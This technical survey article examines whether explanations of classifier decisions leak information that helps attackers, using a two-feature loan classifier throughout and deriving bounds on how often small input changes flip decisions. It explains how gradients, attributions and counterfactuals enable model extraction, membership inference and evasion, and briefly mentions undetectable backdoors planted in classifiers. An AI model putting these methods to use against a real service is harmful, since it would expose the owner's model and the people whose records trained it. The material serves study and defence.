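# Whether releasing explanations of classifier decisions leaks information that enables attacks

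## Classifiers, explanations and what an attacker wants

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A learning method fits the classifier to past records, and an organisation then runs it on new cases. Many organisations also release an explanation, which is any information about an individual decision beyond the decision itself. An explanation describes the classifier, and sometimes the people whose records trained it, so researchers have asked whether outsiders can use it for attacks. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) selected 57 articles from 2019 to 2024 on the conflict between privacy and explanation.

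Most classifiers compute a number, the score, from the features of the input (recorded facts such as an income or the brightness of a pixel) and then compare the score with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another. An outsider usually interacts with the classifier through queries. A query is one input sent to the service together with everything the service returns, which may be only the class, or label, or may also include the score or an explanation.

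### A loan classifier with two features

Suppose a bank scores each applicant with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, where x₁ might be income and x₂ savings, each on a scale the bank chooses. The bank approves applicants who score zero or more, so the decision boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the bank refuses her.

If the bank returns only the label, she learns that (1, 1) is on the refusal side of the boundary. She cannot tell how close the boundary is or which way it runs, so she does not know whether a little more income would be enough or whether savings count for more. If the bank also returns the score, she learns that she is three points short, but not what would earn her those points.

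### What each kind of explanation hands over

An input gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For a neural network, software computes it by backpropagation, the repeated differentiation also used in training. The bank's gradient is (3, 4) at every input, so one more unit of x₁ adds three points and one more unit of x₂ adds four. If the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, the gradient gives her both weights. If she also has the score, she can calculate the threshold, 3 + 4 − (−3) = 10, and recover the complete classifier from one query. With the label and the gradient but no score, she would know the weights and only that the threshold is above 7. This works because the example is linear. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so a single gradient describes the network only near the input where it was computed.

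A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its influence on the decision. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih et al., 2026) gives the formulas for the common methods, including SHAP and LIME. SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline input. It switches one feature from the baseline's value to hers, records the change in the classifier's score, and averages that change over all combinations of the other features. With a baseline of (2, 2), x₁ gets 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 and x₂ gets 4 × (1 − 2) = −4, which add up to the gap between her score of −3 and the baseline's score of +4. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, gets the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, counting nearer copies more heavily. The weights of that model are the explanation, and for the bank's scores they would be close to 3 and 4. Two attributions of the same decision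 can therefore reveal different information, since LIME's numbers here are roughly the bank's weights and SHAP's combine those weights with the applicant's own data.

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the one explained that the classifier decides differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have got the loan. To find a counterfactual they hold the classifier fixed and search for the input x′ that minimises

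λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a score that misses the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. They raise λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

With straight-line distance, the applicant's nearest counterfactual is (1.36, 1.48). It is 0.6 away from her and scores zero, so it sits on the boundary. The step from her to the counterfactual is (0.36, 0.48), a ratio of 3 to 4, and it runs at right angles to the boundary. Anyone who knows that the classifier is linear and that the bank used straight-line distance can draw the whole boundary from this one answer.

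Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance, which adds up the absolute change in each feature divided by how much that feature typically varies. This distance favours counterfactuals that change few features. If x₁ and x₂ vary equally, the nearest counterfactual becomes (1, 1.75), which means saving more with the same income. That advice is easier to follow. It also gives away less, since it reveals only one point on the boundary and the fact that x₂ weighs more than x₁.

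The choice of distance matters on real data too. In the same work, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would bring one student's slightly above-average prediction down to the average. Under plain squared distance, the answer was to cut the student's earlier grade-point average from 3.1 to 1.5 and leave the entrance-exam score almost unchanged. With each feature scaled by its spread, the answer was to cut the exam score from 39 to 34 and leave the grade-point average at about 3.0.

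A counterfactual can be taken directly from the training data, so that the applicant would receive a real customer's record. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, studied a tool called DiCE, restricted to counterfactuals from the training data. They describe this restriction as the usual way to keep counterfactuals realistic.

Some explanations reveal training records by design. One kind shows influential training examples, which are records that contributed a great deal to the decision. Influence functions, a common way to find these records, estimate how the model's output would change if a single record had been given slightly more weight in training. They do this without retraining the model. Allana and colleagues point out that explanations by example are easy for people to understand, but can breach privacy because they reveal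 data points.

A global surrogate covers all of a classifier's decisions at once. It is a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained on the classifier's answers and published as a summary. The recipient gets an approximate copy of the classifier without querying it.

### Reasons to explain and reasons to attack

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should let an affected person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change next time. Developers use the same explanations to find errors and bias, and some organisations also use them to meet regulatory duties.

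Attackers have four goals that matter here. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies evasion as a violation of integrity and the other three as compromises of privacy.

Evasion means changing an input so that the classifier gives the decision the attacker wants. It harms whoever relies on the decision, such as a bank that lends to someone it meant to refuse or a user whose filter lets a malicious email through.

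Model extraction means building a copy of a model, called a surrogate, from its answers to queries. The direct victim is the owner, who wanted to keep the model confidential. Vassilev and colleagues add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker can use a good copy to prepare attacks that would normally require inside knowledge. They classify extraction as a privacy attack, as the field usually does, although it leaks a company's secret rather than a person's.

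Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

Reconstruction means recovering all or part of a private record from released outputs. The record may come from the training data, or it may be the one whose classification the service has just explained. The applicant's income could leak through her refusal letter even if the bank never used her data for training.

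An attacker can achieve one of these goals without making progress on the others. For example, the applicant who holds the score and the gradient (3, 4) has extracted the bank's entire model but has learned nothing about any individual customer.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Security researchers commonly sort attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, and a black-box attacker can only send queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) find these labels too coarse in *SoK*, a systematic review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. A service can keep every parameter secret and still return exact gradients, and the loan example shows that the secrecy then offers little protection. The researchers therefore consider separately how an attacker obtains the explanation. Müssener and colleagues similarly distinguish access to the model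 from access to the explainer, and one-time from unlimited access.

In the simplest case, the attacker sends a query and the service includes an explanation in its reply. The owner has some control over this access, because they decide what the service returns, to whom and how often.

An attacker can also derive an explanation from predictions, so switching off the explanation feature does not prevent attackers from getting one. Suppose the bank returns scores without explanations. The applicant asks about (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) and gets −3, 0 and 1. The second and third scores exceed the first by 3 and 4, so the gradient is (3, 4). For larger models, attackers train their own copy of the model and generate explanations from the copy.

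An attacker can also use reports made for other people. A service may legitimately explain a decision to a customer, who then shares the report, or someone may leak, intercept or steal it. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, the attacker first sends his own inputs to learn how SHAP scores relate to features, then applies what he learned to a victim's report. How long the organisation keeps such reports and who can read them matter more here than limits on queries.

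Developers and auditors with privileged access may also see quantities that no public service returns, such as how strongly a training record influenced the model's prediction for that same record. Attacks that need this access can be a real threat from insiders, but they are poor evidence about how dangerous a public explanation service is.

Finally, the owner may release a global artefact, such as a global surrogate. Anyone who has it can study it for as long as they like, with no query limit, and the owner cannot take it back.

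Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to identify the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record it contains, and the adversary. The applicant who probes the bank with her own details is all three. If a thief opens her refusal letter, the thief is the adversary, she is only the data subject, and the caller may have been a clerk at the bank.

### Marginal leakage

The damage an attacker can do with an explanation is a different quantity from the damage the explanation adds. Marginal leakage is the second of these: how much better an attack does with the explanation than the same attack does without it, all else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

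Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here A is the attack, o is the prediction that the service returns, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries the attacker may send. M measures the attack's success, with higher values meaning more success. For extraction, M could be fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. For membership inference, it could be the share of true members the attack finds at a fixed, low false-positive rate. If M measures error instead, the order of subtraction is reversed.

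The marginal leakage can vary greatly with K and Q. Suppose the applicant sees the score, knows that the classifier is linear, and has one query. The gradient lets her copy the bank's classifier exactly, whereas without it she has one equation for three unknowns, so the marginal leakage is large. With three well-chosen queries, she can copy the classifier exactly from the scores alone, so the marginal leakage of the gradient is zero. If the bank returned only labels, the gradient would remain useful to her over many more queries.

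Published attacks that use explanations often also send more queries or train a better attack model, so their success does not show that the explanations were responsible. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested for this in *Please Tell Me More*, which makes it an unusually good case. Their membership inference attack on image classifiers alters the pixels that an attribution marks as most or least important, queries the model again, and tracks how quickly its confidence falls. Confidence tends to fall faster for images from the training data when the important pixels are altered. For comparison, they also ran the procedure without explanations, altering patches of similar-looking pixels instead. The figures below give the share of training images that each attack identified at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Grad-CAM is an attribution method that produces a heat map of the image.

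| Image dataset | Older attack, model outputs only | New procedure, no explanations | New procedure with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack in the last column was ten times as effective as the one in the first, but 3.4 of the 4.5 percentage points gained came from the new procedure rather than the explanations. On CINIC-10, the procedure alone did no better than the older attack, and the explanations accounted for the whole gain. On GTSRB, the explanations added 0.1 percentage points.

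Even this control is imperfect, because patches of similar pixels also give some guidance about the image. When Liu and colleagues took the Grad-CAM maps from a stand-in model instead of the target, the CIFAR-100 figure dropped to 2.8%, below the figure for the patches.

Percentages in this literature need the same care. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that explanation methods can leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had found. Because that earlier work, an attack by Liu and colleagues, also used explanations, the figure measures how much attacks have improved. It doesn't show how much of the leaked information an attacker could have obtained without any explanation.

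## Worst-case disagreement between nearby inputs: definition and bounds

The applicant the bank refused at (1, 1) is 0.6 from the decision boundary. How many other applicants are that close depends on the classifier and on who applies. Explanations don't change that number, because they can only help someone find a nearby input that gets a different decision. Learning theory has a measure of how common such inputs are, and several bounds on it that an organisation can compute before it releases anything.

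### Disagreement at one input and on average

Choose a classifier h, a way of measuring distance and a radius r. There is disagreement at an input x if some input x′ within distance r of x gets a different label. The local disagreement D_r(h) is the probability that this happens at a random input:

D_r(h) = P[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r has h(x′) ≠ h(x)].

The random input x comes from the population the classifier serves. If 80 of every 1,000 loan applicants are within distance r of an input that gets the opposite decision, D_r(h) is 8%. The definition takes the worst case over x′, since one such neighbour is enough for x to count, and averages over x.

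Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call this quantity boundary volume. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call it prediction-change risk and contrast it with two definitions that use true labels. One compares the classifier's label for the altered input with the original input's true label, and the other compares it with the altered input's true label.

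If a loan applicant saves more until the bank approves her, the prediction has changed, so D_r counts her. But if she has also become creditworthy, the bank has made no mistake. A perfect classifier can therefore still have a lot of local disagreement. D_r counts every decision that a small change can flip, even when the change is an honest one that counterfactual explanations are meant to encourage.

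For a score f, the corresponding worst case is the largest gap |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs at most r apart. For the bank, this gap is 5r, because a step of length one in the direction of (3, 4) adds five points. The oscillation of f at x is a local version, defined as the highest score within distance r of x minus the lowest.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) connects oscillation to labels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the owner draws the approval threshold uniformly at random from that range, the probability of disagreement at x equals the oscillation at x, because the decision changes near x when the threshold falls between the lowest and highest scores there. The expected D_r therefore equals the average oscillation over inputs. If the score varies by an average of 0.05 within the radius around an input, D_r averages 5% over all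 thresholds. It can be much higher at a threshold where many applicants' scores cluster.

### Why the worst pair is uninformative

A stricter measure would replace the average with a test of whether any two inputs within distance r get different labels. On a connected input space, such as all real-valued combinations of income and savings, every non-constant classifier gives different labels to some such pair, however small r is.

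Repeated halving proves that inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. The bank refuses (1, 1) and approves (2, 2). The midpoint (1.5, 1.5) scores 0.5, so the bank approves it, and the decision must switch between (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). The next midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), scores −1.25, so the bank refuses it, and the decision must switch between (1.25, 1.25) and (1.5, 1.5). After ten halvings, a refused input and an approved one are 0.0014 apart. The method works for any two inputs with different labels, because whichever label the midpoint gets, one half of the segment still has ends with different labels.

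A similar argument applies to yes/no features, which have no midpoints. If we change a refused applicant's features one at a time until they match an approved applicant's, the label has to switch at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in a single feature but get different labels.

The worst pair therefore cannot distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, but an average over the data can, because it depends on whether real applicants are near the boundary. Bounding D_r in advance, however, also requires restricting the class of classifiers, because one that labels the plane like a chessboard, with squares narrower than r, has D_r = 100% on any data.

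Classifiers with simple formulas can have almost as high a D_r. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of a classifier that multiplies its features together and approves when the product is positive. The label flips when one feature changes sign, so the distance to the boundary is the smallest absolute value among the features. With 100 independent standard normal features and r = 0.01, D_r is about 55%, compared with at most 0.8% for any linear classifier on the same data.

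High accuracy does not rule out large disagreement between nearby inputs. Lange and colleagues cite a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who used cryptography to show that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a classifier. Tiny changes to an input then control the output, and the customer has no feasible way to detect the backdoor.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier approves when w·x ≥ b, where w lists the weights. A step v changes w·x by w·v. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖′ here, is the largest value of w·v over all steps of length one, so a step of length r can change w·x by at most r‖w‖′. There is disagreement at x when

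|w·x − b| ≤ r‖w‖′.

Exact equality depends on how the classifier treats ties, which have probability zero for continuous data. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x − b| / ‖w‖′, where ‖·‖′ is the dual norm. The applicant at (1, 1) is three points short, and their distance from the boundary depends on the norm the bank uses.

| Distance between two inputs | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | Nearest approved input |
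|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (1.36, 1.48) |
| Largest change in any one feature | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (1.43, 1.43) |
| Sum of the changes | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (1, 1.75) |

The choice of distance matters far more when there are many features. With 10,000 independent standard normal features, each with weight 1, and b = 0, the sum w·x has a standard deviation of 100. A Euclidean step of length 0.01 changes the sum by at most 1, so D_r is 0.8%. If every feature can change by 0.01 at once, the sum can change by 100, or one standard deviation, and D_r is 68%.

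A single bound covers all linear classifiers under Euclidean distance. Divide w and b by the length of w, so that the weights become a direction u of length one and the threshold becomes c. Disagreement then means that the projection u·x lies within r of c, an interval of width 2r. If the density of the data along any direction never exceeds M, the probability of landing in that interval is at most 2rM, so

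D_r(h) ≤ 2rM for every linear classifier h.

For standard normal data, M is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the bound is about 8% when r = 0.1. Lange and colleagues prove the same bound. Lange and Vasilyan show that D_r stays proportional to r for a broader family of standardised, single-peaked distributions with thin tails.

The bound does not depend on w or b, so an organisation can calculate it before training a classifier. It is nearly exact when the boundary runs through the middle of the data. If the boundary is two standard deviations from the centre, as when a bank refuses only the weakest 2% of applicants, D_r at r = 0.1 is about 1.1%. The bound fails when many inputs share the same value. If half of all applicants report exactly the same income, the density along that feature is unbounded, and a boundary placed just beside that income has all of them within r of it. Yes/no features cause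 the same problem.

For standard normal data, 8% is also the minimum local disagreement for any classifier that approves exactly half of the inputs, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that such a classifier has at least as much as a linear one through the centre. Diochnos and colleagues prove a comparable limit for inputs made of n uniformly random yes/no features. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these inputs, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n features (117 out of 10,000) can raise the error rate to 50%. They count an error when the classifier's output differs from the true label of the altered input. Real data are not uniformly random, so the figure describes an idealised case.

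For more complicated classifiers on standard normal data, Lange and colleagues give bounds that are all proportional to r. In the table, C is a constant that may differ from row to row.

| Approval region | Upper bound on D_r |
|---|---|
| One side of a plane | 0.8r |
| A ball | Cr |
| Inputs that meet all of m linear conditions | Cr√(log m) |
| A box, with limits on each of d features | Cr√(log d) |
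| Any logical combination of m linear conditions | 0.8mr |
| Any convex region in d dimensions | Cr·d^(1/4) |

A small change can alter the decision of a logical combination of m conditions only if it alters at least one of them, so the probability that the decision changes is at most m times the linear bound. A decision tree that compares single features with cut-offs is a combination of this kind. With 50 comparisons and r = 0.01, its local disagreement is at most 40%, which is a weak guarantee.

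### Scores that change slowly

A score f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| is never more than L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose the classifier approves when f is at least zero, and x and x′ get different labels. Zero then lies between their scores, so |f(x)| is at most the gap between them, and for inputs within distance r the gap is at most Lr. Therefore

D_r(h) ≤ P[|f(x)| ≤ Lr].

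For the bank, L is 5, so with r = 0.1 the bound is the share of applicants who score within half a point of zero. The bank can count these applicants in its files without searching for nearby inputs. The bound is exact for a linear score if L is the dual norm of the weights.

The bound can be very loose for other scores, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere. Take f(x) = tanh(100x₁), which is close to −1 or +1 almost everywhere and jumps between them near x₁ = 0. L is 100, so with r = 0.01 the bound covers everyone. But the decision depends only on the sign of x₁, and if x₁ is standard normal, only 0.8% of people are within r of the decision boundary. Lange and colleagues met this problem when designing a learning algorithm. A score that closely imitates yes/no labels needs a sharp transition, which a small Lipschitz constant rules out, so they limited the average oscillation instead.

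### Estimating disagreement from a sample

An organisation can also estimate D_r by checking a random sample of records. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 4,600 records give an estimate within two percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Checking each record takes a calculation if the classifier is linear, and usually a search with many queries if it is not.

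That figure assumes the organisation chose the classifier without looking at those records. If the organisation picked it from many candidates because it did well on them, part of its success may be luck. The estimate then has to be close to the truth for every classifier in the hypothesis class at once, and whether that is possible depends on the class's VC dimension.

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, illustrates it with straight lines in the plane. Lines can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can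 isolate it. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

The same definition applies to any collection of sets if we treat membership in a set as the label. If the collection has VC dimension V, a sample size of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to ensure that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of the sample in each set is within ε of that set's true probability, simultaneously for all the sets.

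For error rates, the relevant sets are the regions where each classifier is wrong, and V is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class itself. For local disagreement, the relevant sets are margin areas. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines a classifier's margin area as the set of inputs whose predicted label some allowed change would flip. For a line in the plane, this is the strip of points within distance r of the line. The margin class is the collection of margin areas of all classifiers in the hypothesis class. If the margin class has finite VC dimension, a large enough sample estimates D_r well for every classifier in the hypothesis class, even without true labels.

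Robust loss, unlike the margin area, depends on the true labels. It is 1 at a record if the classifier mislabels the record or any allowed change of it, and 0 otherwise. Ashtiani and colleagues observe that a record has robust loss 1 when it lies in the error region, the margin area or both. The unions of these two regions, one for each classifier, form the robust loss class. If D is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class plus that of the margin class, a sample of order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to estimate the average robust loss of every classifier. The classifier with the lowest robust loss on the sample then has an average robust loss close to the lowest in the hypothesis class.

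They expect most natural combinations of classifiers and distances to meet this condition. Linear classifiers meet it. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) proves that, with d features and allowed changes in a ball, there is no set of d + 2 labelled points on which linear classifiers can produce every pattern of robust loss. The robust loss class therefore has VC dimension at most d + 1, which is the VC dimension of ordinary linear classification.

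The condition also holds when each input has at most k allowed changes, for example because the bank considers only a fixed list of adjustments. Together, n inputs and their changes make up at most nk points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label these points in at most about (enk/V)^V ways, where e ≈ 2.718, and the labels determine the robust loss at all n inputs. Shattering n inputs requires 2^n patterns of robust loss, which is impossible once n exceeds a constant times V log k. Allowing 1,000 changes therefore increases the bound by a factor of about ten. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2018) had an overhead of k log k, which later work by Attias and others reduced to log k.

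### A simple class for which the sample misleads

If infinitely many changes to an input are allowed, a class can have a small VC dimension while its margin class has an infinite one. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner (one that always outputs a classifier from the class) can learn robustly.

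For a sample of m records, the construction uses 3m inputs whose sets of allowed changes do not overlap. The relevant classifiers label all 3m inputs correctly, but each classifier mislabels an allowed change to each of m inputs. For every choice of m inputs, some classifier fails in this way on exactly those inputs. No two classifiers mislabel the same changed input, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

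Let the population be a random 2m of the 3m inputs. One of the classifiers has no weak spot in this population. The learner sees at most m of the population's inputs and can choose a classifier that is safe on all of them. That classifier's m weak spots then lie among the unseen inputs, at least half of which belong to the population. On average, at least m/2 of the 2m population inputs therefore have a weak spot, so the true disagreement averages at least 25% even though the sample shows none.

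The class contains such a block for every m, so collecting more data does not help. Ashtiani and colleagues note that the allowed changes can be all inputs within distance r under a suitable metric, so the example applies to D_r. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) prove that even a familiar class, linear classifiers, can fail in the same way. Their proof uses artificially designed sets of allowed changes, which they consider unlikely to occur in practice.

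Improper learners, which may output a classifier from outside the class, avoid the problem. In the construction above, a majority vote of three different classifiers is right everywhere, since at most one of the three is wrong at any point. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension. The method fits a robust classifier to each of many random resamples of the data and takes the majority label. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses a similar vote to prove that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The 2019 bound on the amount of data needed was exponential in the VC dimension.

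The remaining difficulty is computation. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension V, any method that relies on repeated robust fitting needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 fits, no matter how much data it has.

Learning with tolerance relaxes the goal by comparing the learner's robust loss at radius r with the best that the class can achieve at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a two-step method for the case where some classifier in the class has zero robust loss at the larger radius. It finds a classifier with the lowest robust loss on the sample at that radius, then labels each new input by the majority vote of that classifier's labels within distance γr. The vote removes small pockets of the wrong label. The amount of data needed is proportional to the VC dimension, and also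 grows with the number of features and, slowly, as γ shrinks. The vote takes the result outside the class, and they prove that some such step is unavoidable because proper learning can fail even with tolerance.

### From disagreement to wrong decisions

The average robust loss is the adversarial risk: the share of records that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker may move each one by up to r and the true label stays fixed. It depends on both the ordinary error rate and D_r. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, published an inequality in November 2026 that links the three. Let E_0 be the classifier's ordinary error rate minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, and let E_r be its adversarial risk minus that same lowest rate. Then

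½(E_0 + D_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E_0 + D_r.

The proof works input by input. If no allowed change flips the label, the attacker gains nothing, so the input contributes equally to E_r and E_0. If some change does flip it, the attacker can produce either label and so can always cause an error. Suppose the best possible classifier would be wrong at that input with probability p, which is at most ½. The input then contributes 1 − p to E_r, which is between ½ and 1, and either 0 or 1 − 2p to E_0. Both sides of the inequality follow. The factor of ½ is needed for inputs whose true label is equally likely to be either class, because any classifier would be wrong there half the time without an attack.

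The boundary term D_r counts every input whose label an allowed change can flip, including inputs the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose a bank misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants, and small changes could flip the decision for 30 of those 100 and for 50 of the other 900. The error rate is 10% and D_r is 8%. Their sum, 18%, is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is 15% because the 30 were already errors.

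An exact formula, which Zhang and colleagues trace to papers from 2019 and 2023, adds only the 50 correctly judged applicants. But to count them, the bank must know who would have repaid, while D_r requires only a sample of applications.

The inequality also shows why an organisation can't simply reduce D_r to zero. Suppose a narrow pocket of applicants who should be approved is surrounded by applicants who should not. A classifier that rejects everyone in the pocket makes errors there, while one that approves them has a boundary around the pocket, so nearby applicants on opposite sides get different decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with 400 records in which they chose the amount of smoothing to minimise either ordinary or adversarial error. D_r rose sharply with r when they minimised ordinary error, but stayed much lower, with a modest loss of accuracy, when they minimised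 adversarial error.

Lange and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion than Zhang and colleagues, but they use a different benchmark. For normally distributed data, their algorithm finds a classifier with low local disagreement whose error rate nearly matches that of the best such classifier. Zhang and colleagues compare with the best classifier of any kind, which may rely on boundaries that low disagreement rules out.

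### What a counterfactual proves

The exact nearest counterfactual to an input, at distance d, determines whether any input within a given radius gets a different label. No input closer than d does, but the counterfactual does. The applicant who receives (1.36, 1.48) knows that no change smaller than 0.6 will get her the loan, and she knows one change of 0.6 that will. If an organisation has exact counterfactuals for a random sample of records, the share with d ≤ r estimates D_r for every r.

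Only an exact search guarantees that no closer counterfactual exists. The method of Wachter and colleagues can return a counterfactual that is not the nearest when the classifier is a neural network, and a tool that offers only training records will usually miss the nearest one too. Such a counterfactual still proves that an input at that distance gets a different decision. A score combined with a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance to any such input. With a score of −3 and L = 5, no input closer than 0.6 can flip the decision, but these two numbers are not enough to find one that does.

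A counterfactual that is nearest under one distance measure gives partial information about the nearest one under another. The counterfactual at (1, 1.75) is nearest when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, which here is 0.75. With two features, this sum is at least the Euclidean distance and at most √2 times it, so the nearest input with a different classification is between 0.53 and 0.75 away in Euclidean distance.

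D_r measures how much there is to exploit, whether or not the bank explains its decisions. Explanations affect how easily someone can find the flips. With 10,000 features, a step in a random direction typically changes a linear score about a hundredth as much as the best step of the same length, and a single reply containing the input gradient gives the best Euclidean direction. The gap can be wider still for someone who sees only labels. Ashtiani and colleagues (2020) prove that no fixed number of label queries is enough to estimate adversarial risk to any desired accuracy for all linear classifiers, even with two features and Euclidean distance. With exact nearest counterfactuals and the true labels, one reply per sampled record is enough.

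## How explanations help an attacker change a decision

The bank refused the applicant at (1, 1) but would give her the loan at (1.36, 1.48), and a counterfactual explanation gives her that second point. Someone trying to fool the bank would search for the same point and call it an adversarial example. Under the usual definition, given in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021), the change is too small for people to notice, so the input's true class stays the same, but the classifier's output changes.

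### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner has almost the same form as Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactuals. It minimises

c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′),

where ℓ is positive until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and c sets how much that matters. Another attack, DeepFool, repeatedly takes the step −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇f is the input gradient. At (1, 1) the bank's score is −3, the gradient is (3, 4) and its squared length is 25. The step is therefore (0.36, 0.48), which leads to exactly the bank's counterfactual.

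Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how far apart the two kinds of solution can be when the score is linear with weights w. Let m be the target score minus the current score, and let λ be the weight on distance (Wachter and colleagues put λ on the other term). The counterfactual search moves the input by m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²), and Carlini and Wagner's attack moves it by c·w. Both steps run straight towards the boundary, so only their lengths can differ. The paper's bound on the distance between the two results is

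‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.

The actual distance is |m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c|·‖w‖, which is zero when c = m/(λ + ‖w‖²). The bound can be much larger because it allows for directions in which neither method moves. For the bank with λ = 1 and c = 3/26, the distance is zero and the bound is about 14.4. The paper gives a different condition for equality, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) and c = m/‖w‖², which conflicts with its formula for the counterfactual. For the bank, that λ leaves the counterfactual at a score of −0.12, which is still a refusal. The counterfactual reaches the boundary only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

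The similarity also appears in real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on records of income and of bail decisions, then ranked the features by how much the counterfactuals and DeepFool's adversarial examples changed them. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for income and 0.97 for bail.

A useful counterfactual should describe a person who could exist. Plausibility does not always distinguish counterfactuals from attacks, though, because some attacks also use a generative model of the data to search only among realistic inputs. When the researchers compared one of these attacks with a counterfactual method of the same type, the correlations were 0.98 and 1.00.

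These comparisons let the counterfactual methods change every feature. A lender's tool would normally hold some features fixed, such as age, which would make its counterfactuals less similar to adversarial examples. Attackers also face restrictions, since a malware author can only make changes that leave the program working. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples therefore differ more in their purpose and permitted changes than in their mathematics.

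### Which features have to change

For a classifier made of rules, the reasons for a decision are exactly related to the ways to reverse it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a rule with three yes/no features, which approves when the first two are both present or the third is. A lender would be applying this rule if it approved anyone who has a steady job and savings, or who has a guarantor.

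A sufficient set is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A flipping set is a set of features that can reverse the decision if only they change. The table lists the minimal sets, from which no feature can be dropped, for two applicants the lender refuses.

| The applicant has | Sufficient sets | Flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| A job only | {savings, guarantor} | {savings}, {guarantor} |
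| None of the three | {job, guarantor}, {savings, guarantor} | {guarantor}, {job, savings} |

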